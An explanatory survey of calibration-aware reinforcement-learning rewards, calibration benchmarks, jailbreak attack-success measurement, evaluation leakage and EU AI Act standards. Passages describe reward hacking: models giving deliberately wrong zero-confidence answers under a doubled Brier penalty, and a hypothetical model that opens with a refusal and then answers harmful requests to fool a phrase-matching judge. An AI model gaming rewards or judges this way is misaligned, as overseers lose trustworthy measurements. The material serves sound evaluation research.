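Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes a reply, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score doesn't have to change smoothly with the parameters, so developers can reward right answers directly instead of using a smooth substitute, as they do when training a classifier.

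The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p, whatever confidence the model states. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.05, while admitting ignorance gets 0.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from this reward. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², so

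expected reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The derivative with respect to q is 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(p − q). It is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected reward is highest at q = p. The same expression can be written as

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p = 0.7 of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, stating 90% earns 0.45 and stating 100% earns 0.40. The average reward for stating p is p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual probability of being right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties, and extend them to other bounded proper scoring rules if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

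*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward of Damani and colleagues by averaging over different tolerances for error. Suppose a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t, and no answer 0. Answering then has a positive expected score only if p is above t. If t is uniform between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever q is above t, a right answer scores q − q²/2 on average and a wrong one −q²/2. Doubling both gives the reward.

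### Calibration and accuracy after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had to recognise when it lacked information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, which included questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives results for the model's stated confidence, with ECE computed over ten bins.

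| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: Brier score | Other data: accuracy | Other data: ECE | Other data: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

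After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's ECE and Brier score both equal its share of wrong answers, on HotpotQA and on the other data. A model that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores. The trained model's AUROC is 0.50, so its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling couldn't fix that, since it would only replace one constant confidence with another.

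The Brier term reduces ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement is in calibration rather than informativeness. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.24, not much worse than the 0.21 achieved with the Brier term. On the other datasets, the Brier term more than halves the ECE, but stated confidence is still off by about 21 percentage points.

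The classifier in the table is a second copy of the language model, trained to predict whether the first copy's answer is right. It nearly matches the Brier reward on HotpotQA but does worse on the other data. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems instead, the classifier had the better Brier score on mathematics (0.15 against 0.17), and the best classifier tied with the Brier reward on other subjects at 0.28. The Brier reward therefore does not consistently outperform post-hoc calibration, but it does not require running a second large model.

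Token probabilities can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. For the HotpotQA model trained on the right-or-wrong reward, the average token probability of the answer had an ECE of 0.36, even though its AUROC of 0.72 was slightly above the 0.69 for stated confidence after training with the Brier term. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually reaches an answer while reasoning, so it gives the answer's tokens probabilities near 1 when it writes them out. Rescaling might correct much of this error, because the ranking is already good, but their main comparison doesn't include it.

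The improvement comes mainly from the Brier term in the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the instruction from the model trained with the Brier term raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward by also using the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

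### When a wrong answer earns more

The balance between correctness and calibration matters because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. It can always be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The table shows an honest model's expected reward under three reward functions.

| Reward | Certainly wrong, states 0% | 30% chance of being right | 70% chance of being right |
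|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0 | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| Minus the Brier score alone | 0 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

Suppose a language model is rewarded 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus k times the Brier score of its stated confidence. If it answers correctly with probability p and states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). This rises with p over the whole range only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, whenever p is below one half, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by trying to answer correctly and stating p.

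Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models learn to exploit this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a similar version of HotpotQA and grouped the test questions by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
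| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as would be expected if the model stops attempting the questions it is least likely to get right. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Training on the Brier score or log loss alone reduced accuracy to almost zero on every dataset.

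A reward that gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly doesn't always make it do so. With the doubled Brier term, accuracy collapsed on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but barely changed on BigMath, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. A reward without this incentive can also produce a less accurate model. One that combines Brier-like and logarithmic penalties meets all the conditions of Tan and colleagues, yet accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems was 33%, compared with 53% when the model was rewarded for correctness alone.

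A Brier reward is safe without a correctness term when the model can't influence the outcome it forecasts. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, for example, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) give models a biological hypothesis and related experimental results, and ask for the probability that the hypothesis is true. A model can't make the hypothesis false to improve its score.

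Half of Igoe and colleagues' hypotheses are true, so a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better. They could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their stated probabilities were too low. Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model with 30 billion parameters in several ways. Reinforcement learning on the Brier score gave the lowest calibration error, 0.032 on a smoothed measure. A version trained with cross-entropy to output a probability directly had a calibration error of 0.066 but the best Brier score (0.177) and AUROC (0.82).

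When trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third, the cross-entropy version stayed calibrated but lost its ability to rank hypotheses. A low calibration error in a new area could therefore hide how little the model has learned about it. Post-hoc rescaling also came close to the trained models' calibration without improving the ranking, but it needs labelled outcomes from the new area.

Reinforcement learning isn't necessary when the right answer is known and the model chooses from a fixed list. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) trains directly on a proper scoring rule, which has the same optimum but avoids the noise from sampling one answer at a time. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen answer was right.

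Most of these methods base the reward on a proper score for each answer rather than on ECE, so they need no bins, and stating the same confidence every time doesn't earn the highest reward. Tan and colleagues describe an exception, in which Ma and colleagues reward a small absolute gap between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. That reward isn't a proper scoring rule, so a model that reports its actual confidence may not earn the highest reward.

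### Calibration error as a benchmark score

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, introduced a set of difficult academic questions that scores models on calibration as well as accuracy. The final version has 2,500 questions. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, each model gives an answer and a confidence, and another language model compares the answer with the answer key. The calibration score is a root-mean-square (RMS) error:

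RMS calibration error = sqrt(Σ_b (n_b/n) × (acc(b) − conf(b))²)

The RMS error squares the gaps, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. For the 100 predictions in the first section's example, with gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, the RMS error is 0.084 and the ECE is 0.080.

The code sorts the answers by stated confidence and divides them into bins with a fixed number of answers. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science proofs, uses the same code with 40 answers per bin, and *AssertBench* (2025) uses the same rule with 50. Sampling noise gives even a perfectly calibrated model a nonzero RMS calibration error, which depends on the bin size. If the model has probability p of being right on each answer, this error is about sqrt(p(1 − p)/bin size), or 6% for bins of 40 at p = 0.8. Adding questions doesn't reduce it, because that creates more bins, not larger ones.

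Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are far above any such floor. The table gives some of Scale AI's results from 1 May 2026, taken from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Newer models have appeared since.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
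| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% |

Accuracy affects these calibration scores directly. If a model's stated confidence were always 90%, its calibration error would be 86% at 4% accuracy and 44% at 46% accuracy, with the improvement due entirely to accuracy. The gap in calibration error between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro is more informative because their accuracies are similar. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error, so GPT-5.4 Pro's average confidence was at most 82%, while Gemini's could have been as high as 97%.

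The error is also higher because the organisers kept questions that several leading models had failed to answer. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 10% of the questions where it states 90% confidence. On a benchmark made only of those mistakes, it would state 90% confidence and get every answer wrong. Later models probably share some of the leading models' mistakes, so a high error on this benchmark doesn't show that they are equally overconfident on ordinary questions.

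*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that calibration error doesn't measure how often a model invents answers. If a model gives every answer 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all the answers are wrong and 100% when they are all right.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) avoids these extremes by ranking models on the Brier score. Of 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester scored 0.105 with only 70.5% accuracy. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

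Overconfidence also varies between recent models on less extreme questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% to 100% for almost all its answers. When the evidence was clearly presented, its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were correct. Claude Fable 5's confidence averaged 94.5% for its answers in the same range, and 94.8% of them were correct. When the evidence was buried, Fable 5 was overconfident by 4.6 percentage points, but chance could explain a gap of that size because there were only 81 answers.

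### How many attempts an attack gets

Attack success for a language model usually means getting a harmful reply to a request that the model should refuse. The success rate depends on the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, which can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. There is no standard perturbation budget and no single correct output.

If an attack has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

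1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

Rates of 2% and 87% can therefore describe the same model and attack. The conversion works only if every request has the same chance of success. The table shows three cases with the same average.

| Chance of success per attempt | Rate with one attempt | Rate with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 87% |
| 4% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 2% | 49% |
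| 100% for one request in 50, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published comparisons can mix these counts. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for an earlier one, but it used the best of 392 replies per request for its own method and a single reply for the earlier one. With 392 replies, even a 1% chance of success per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

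They also sent Llama 2 7B, an older open model, each of the unaltered requests from another study 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as harmful. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had a success rate of 88%, though under a different judge. Much of a method's apparent strength can therefore come from the number of attempts.

### What counts as a success

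Judges make mistakes. If a judge recognises a share TPR of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, then

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

If 1% of replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 3% of harmless ones, the measured attack success rate is 3.9%, mostly from false alarms. Repeated attempts increase the overestimate. If the judge flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful reply will appear to fail on 87% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

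Using the same judge for two models doesn't make their attack success rates comparable, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge labels more harmless replies from the first model as harmful and misses more harmful replies from the second.

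*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) measured how much the judge matters by applying eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under one attack. The table gives the success rates from one human annotator and from the two judges that disagreed most about which model was safer.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
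| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A paper using HarmBench could conclude that Llama 3 is safer, while one using OpenAI Moderation could conclude the opposite. Most of the extra Llama 3 replies that OpenAI Moderation flagged were refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons. HarmBench mostly missed replies containing misinformation. The human labels aren't a perfect standard either, since one of the researchers assigned them alone.

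The cutoff for a harmful score can matter as much as the judge. When one judge scored replies to an attack from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Large differences between attacks were more robust to the choice of judge. All eight judges rated a second attack far more successful than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

The choice of requests can also inflate the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that a published test treated as prohibited. They found that answering would clearly have broken the provider's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

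They conclude that two success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and both tests measure it accurately. Researchers therefore need to match the requests, the attempts and the definition of success, and check the judge's accuracy on each model separately. But of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and five developed their own.

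In adversarial training, a language model may overfit to the judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, as well as to the attacks. Fourteen of the 76 papers searched replies for refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a successful attack. A model trained to score well with such a judge could learn to begin with a refusal and then answer the harmful request anyway. Testing it on attacks not used in training wouldn't reveal this unless the researchers also changed the judge.

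## How should a network be tested on a metric it was trained on?

A researcher who has trained a network on calibration error or attack success should test it on fresh data, measure the property differently from the loss, and report at least one score that the training did not target. The baseline needs the same tuning effort, including temperature scaling. The researcher should make most of these choices before seeing any test results, which could otherwise influence them.

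### Divide the labelled data

The procedure starts with four separate sets of labelled data:

1. The training set fits the network's parameters.
2. The validation set decides the penalty weight λ and the checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from one point in training.
3. The calibration set fits the temperature.
4. The test set supplies the reported scores.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A researcher could train on 40,000 of the 50,000, use 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for calibration, and save the test images for the final evaluation.

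The validation and calibration sets can be the same if the calibrator is a single temperature, because one parameter can hardly overfit 5,000 labels. A more flexible calibrator needs its own data. Otherwise it may score well on the validation images only because it was fitted to them, and the researcher may choose the wrong λ.

Every network should also have the same total amount of labelled data. If a calibration loss needs 4,000 reserved images, the baseline can train on those images in the ordinary way. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of more data.

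### Keep the test set out of every choice

Selection leakage happens when test results influence which network a researcher reports. Suppose a researcher trains ten networks with label smoothing, each with a different smoothing strength, and reports the one with the lowest test ECE. The training loss does not include calibration error, but choosing the network this way still minimises calibration error on the test set.

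Part of the apparent improvement is luck. For m candidates with equal true scores,

expected best measured score ≈ true score + k_m × σ × sqrt(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error and ρ is the correlation between the candidates' errors. The factor k_m is the expected value of the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.87 for 20 candidates and 2.51 for 100.

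If 20 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 50% under some attack and are tested on 1,000 images, the measurement error σ for each is 1.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best checkpoint would score 53% on average, 3 points above its true accuracy. The errors are correlated because all the checkpoints are tested on the same images, and a correlation of 0.75 would halve the excess to 1.5 points. With the same correlation and 10,000 images, the excess would be about 0.5 points, still more than the 0.34-point gap between TRADES and early-stopped PGD training on RobustBench.

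Choosing on validation images keeps this luck out of the test score, but it doesn't remove flaws in the metric. During catastrophic overfitting, for example, accuracy under FGSM jumps while accuracy under PGD falls to zero. A researcher who kept the checkpoint with the best FGSM accuracy on validation images would keep a network with zero accuracy under PGD.

Choosing λ and the checkpoint by validation NLL or Brier score is therefore safer, since both are proper scoring rules, which Van Calster and colleagues say "cannot be fooled". For robustness, the researcher can make these choices using an attack stronger than the training attack and save the strongest attacks for the test.

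Leakage can also build up across research groups. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes traditional benchmarks as fixed test sets that researchers reuse to keep results comparable. If many groups publish only the methods that did well on the same 10,000 images, the published methods have been selected by test score, even if no group used those images to develop its method. Researchers should at least report how many networks and settings they tried.

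### Rescale every network, then measure calibration

The next step is to fit a temperature to every network, including the baseline, on the same calibration images. Otherwise, a calibration loss gets credit for a correction that a single temperature could have made. A fit is faulty if it changes accuracy or if NLL on the calibration images is higher than at a temperature of 1.

The calibration estimator used for testing should differ from the one in the training loss. After training with 15 soft bins, a researcher could report ECE with equal-mass bins and smooth ECE, so that the result doesn't depend on one set of bin boundaries. But mean replacement scores well on every pure calibration measure, so the researcher should also report NLL or the Brier score.

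In Chidambaram and Ge's experiments, histogram binning nearly halved a vision transformer's ECE on ImageNet, but it also lowered accuracy from 85.14% to 82.03% and worsened the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.272. The NLL was infinite because histogram binning can give a class zero probability. The Brier score stays finite, so it is the better choice for calibrators that can do this. Chidambaram and Ge also advise choosing the calibration measure and the score reported with it as a pair. For example, squared calibration error suits the Brier score because it is one of that score's components.

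A measured ECE is hard to interpret without the noise floor, which is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences would get by chance. A researcher can estimate it by randomly marking each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, computing the ECE, and repeating this 1,000 times. If the real ECE lies within the range of simulated values, the test has found no clear miscalibration.

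Bootstrap intervals come from recomputing a score on random resamples of the test set. They work well for accuracy and NLL but can mislead for ECE, because noise raises ECE and resampling adds more noise to what the test set already has. For a perfectly calibrated network whose measured ECE averages 3.2%, the resampled ECE would average about 4.5%.

### Attack the network in ways its training did not

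A network trained against PGD on cross-entropy should be tested with an attack that uses a different loss and one that uses no gradients. AutoAttack includes both. Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently did best in their comparison. They also keep the best perturbation found during the search. Many software libraries return the last one instead, which can make a successful attack look like a failure.

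The final score should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images correctly, one attack makes it misclassify 400 of them, another makes it misclassify 380, and 300 images are in both groups. Together the attacks succeed on 480 images, a success rate of 48%, although neither attack alone exceeds 40%.

At least one attack should target the ways the training method could have lowered the attack success rate without making the network more robust. If training could have changed the network's confidence, the attack should run on a recalibrated copy of the network. If training could have flattened the loss around each image, the attack should start from points far from the image or avoid using gradients.

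Tests also have to vary the attack budget, because a network can resist the changes it was trained on and fail on slightly larger ones. Testing with other norms and kinds of change, such as rotations, shows whether robustness extends beyond the training attack. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when strong CIFAR-10 networks were tested on several kinds of change. That figure comes from a single-author preprint, so it needs confirmation.

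### Change the setting and repeat the training

A network's performance on test images from the same source as its training images is weak evidence of its performance elsewhere. Medical researchers address this with external validation, which tests a model on patients from another place, period or setting. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, their ovarian-tumour model. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Image classifiers can similarly be tested on corrupted photographs or on drawings. The temperature used for calibration should still be fitted on the original kind of image, unless users will have labelled examples of the new kind.

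The researcher should also train each network several times with different random seeds. A bootstrap on the test set measures how much a score depends on the choice of test images, but not how much it would change if the network were retrained. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, mention a similar limit. They ran each language model once per benchmark, so resampling the questions could not capture variation between runs.

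### A worked comparison

All the figures in this table are invented. They describe three networks tested on 10,000 images in ten classes.

| Network (invented) | Clean accuracy | ECE | NLL | ECE, temperature-scaled | NLL, temperature-scaled | Success of one-step attack | Success of strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 3.5% | 0.22 | 0.9% | 0.18 | 72% | 100% |
| Calibration loss | 94% | 1.2% | 0.23 | 1.0% | 0.22 | 60% | 100% |
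| Adversarial training | 85% | 18.0% | 0.62 | 2.0% | 0.50 | 20% | 45% |

The calibration loss does better than the baseline on ECE and the one-step attack, with accuracy one point lower, but these results are not enough to conclude that it improves calibration and robustness. The baseline has a slightly better NLL even before temperature scaling. After scaling, its lead in NLL grows to 0.04, and the calibration loss no longer has a lower ECE. The remaining ECE difference of 0.1 points is too small to matter, since the noise floor for a network this accurate is about 0.5% with ten evenly filled bins.

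The stronger attacks remove the other apparent benefit. They succeed on every image that the baseline or the calibration-loss network classified correctly, so neither network has any measured robustness. The adversarially trained network is still the most robust, but the stronger attacks succeed against it more than twice as often as the weaker ones, and its robust accuracy drops from 68% to 47%.

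The baseline's lead of 0.04 in NLL could be due to chance in training, which can be checked by repeating the training runs. If the researcher trained five pairs of networks and the lead had a standard deviation of 0.015 across the pairs, the 95% interval would be 0.04 ± 2.78 × 0.015/√5, or about 0.02 to 0.06. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation for the lead.

The temperature-scaled baseline is the best choice for a user who expects no attacks. A user who expects small pixel changes may prefer the temperature-scaled adversarial network, despite its lower clean accuracy. The calibration-loss network had the lowest ECE at first, but it isn't the best choice for either user.

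### What the ranking says about safety

A network that ranks well on calibration or robustness may still be unsafe to use, because safety also depends on the decisions it informs. Doctors who use ADNEX often recommend advanced surgery when the estimated probability of malignancy is at least 10%. According to Van Calster and colleagues, using this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

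Suppose a model reports a 6% probability of cancer for patients whose true risk is 14%, and 85% for patients whose true risk is 95%. The second gap is larger, so it adds more to the calibration error if the groups are the same size, but only the first gap changes the advice patients get. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a measure of clinical utility, which weighs missed cancers against unnecessary operations, in addition to statistical scores.

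Capability also complicates the ranking. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that GPT-5 could count as less safe than the much older GPT-2, because it can help with tasks such as weapon design and GPT-2 can't. A calibration score or an attack success rate on photographs wouldn't reflect that difference.

### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise just because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability across dozens of models. The title refers to the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

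For language models, they combined results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, using the direction along which the models differed most. They then computed its rank correlation with each safety score, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They oriented every safety score so that higher meant safer. They measured capability by ImageNet accuracy for vision models, and by accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, when testing calibration in language models.

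| Safety measure | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | Chat models | 0.20 |
| RMS calibration error | Vision | 0.15 |
| Brier score | Chat models | 0.96 |
| Brier score | Vision | 0.99 |
| ANLI, questions collected to fool older models | Chat models | 0.82 |
| GCG, adversarial text added to harmful requests | Chat models | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A, natural photographs that are hard to classify | Vision | 0.98 |
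| PGD at 8/255 | Adversarially trained vision models | −0.42 |

The Brier score ranks models almost exactly as accuracy does, while RMS calibration error has little relation to accuracy. They differ because the Brier score includes a refinement term, which remains even when calibration is perfect. For example, if two networks are right 95% and 70% of the time and always report those rates as their confidence, both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores for correctness are 0.048 and 0.21.

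Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS calibration error over the Brier score. Their advice is compatible with that of Chidambaram and Ge because the two groups consider different comparisons. Ren and colleagues worry about comparing models of different accuracy, where a better Brier score may reflect only higher accuracy. They accept that the Brier score can isolate calibration when researchers compare calibration methods on a single model. Calibration error alone has the opposite weakness, as mean replacement shows. Reporting accuracy, calibration error and a proper score together guards against both mistakes.

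Among the robustness tests, fixed collections of difficult examples now mostly measure capability, whereas PGD and jailbreaks do not. The negative correlation between capability and PGD robustness may reflect the choice of training budget more than any effect of capability. The vision models included many copies of the same architectures trained with perturbation budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255, and a larger budget tends to raise robustness and lower clean accuracy. The jailbreak tests used transfer attacks, which are developed on other models, so they may miss weaknesses that a direct attack would find.

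A low correlation also does not prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because random noise would have a low correlation too. The vision calibration results are somewhat uncertain because the main text mentions 44 models but the appendix lists 27.

Wang and colleagues extended this work in 2026, using four benchmarks for AI agents and up to 22 language models. They didn't retest calibration, but they also found that the link with capability depended on the metric. On R-Judge, in which a model judges whether a recorded agent session is unsafe, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for the F1 score. It was only 0.16 for specificity, the share of harmless sessions that the model recognises as harmless.

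F1 combines the share of unsafe sessions that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Because 52.7% of the sessions are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 score of 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models, all of which can tell the two kinds of session apart to some degree. As with mean replacement, a constant answer scores well without providing any information. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for medical models and found that only F1 was neither proper nor clearly focused on statistical performance or the consequences of decisions.

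Wang and colleagues also show that correlations across a few models can be very unreliable. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge and resistance to harmful tasks on another benchmark had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

Their results on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey instructions planted by an attacker, have the same denominator problem. They calculated attack success only over valid outputs, which made up between 38.7% and 100% of a model's replies. They therefore also computed a lower bound by counting every invalid output as safe, and an upper bound by counting every invalid output as a successful attack.

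### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics they used. The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't mention calibration error or attack success rate. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

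The Act uses the term "robustness" differently from machine-learning researchers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers distinguish adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns natural changes in the data. Article 15 puts errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, but adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity provisions require measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. A provider could therefore report an attack success rate as evidence, but the article doesn't prescribe that metric or a particular attack.

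These duties are not yet in force. According to the *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

More detailed requirements are to come from European standards. A product that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft standard on cybersecurity, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It covers adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. The draft states that it can't guarantee protection against all attacks. It lets providers use alternative measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, provided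 they justify the choice in their documentation.

The draft repeats the Act's definitions of training, validation and testing data. Training data are used to fit the learnable parameters, validation data to help tune the other settings, and testing data to provide "an independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market. A provider who chose λ or a checkpoint by its test score would have used the testing data for validation, so the evaluation would no longer be independent.

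The standards closest to the two metrics are at an earlier stage. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems and two international projects: the published ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness and the unfinished ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring classifier performance. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listing, the general European standards on accuracy and robustness each became a separate project only on 4 August 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the accuracy standard will contain requirements as well as guidance and will apply across sectors, but the page doesn't specify which metrics the standard will require.
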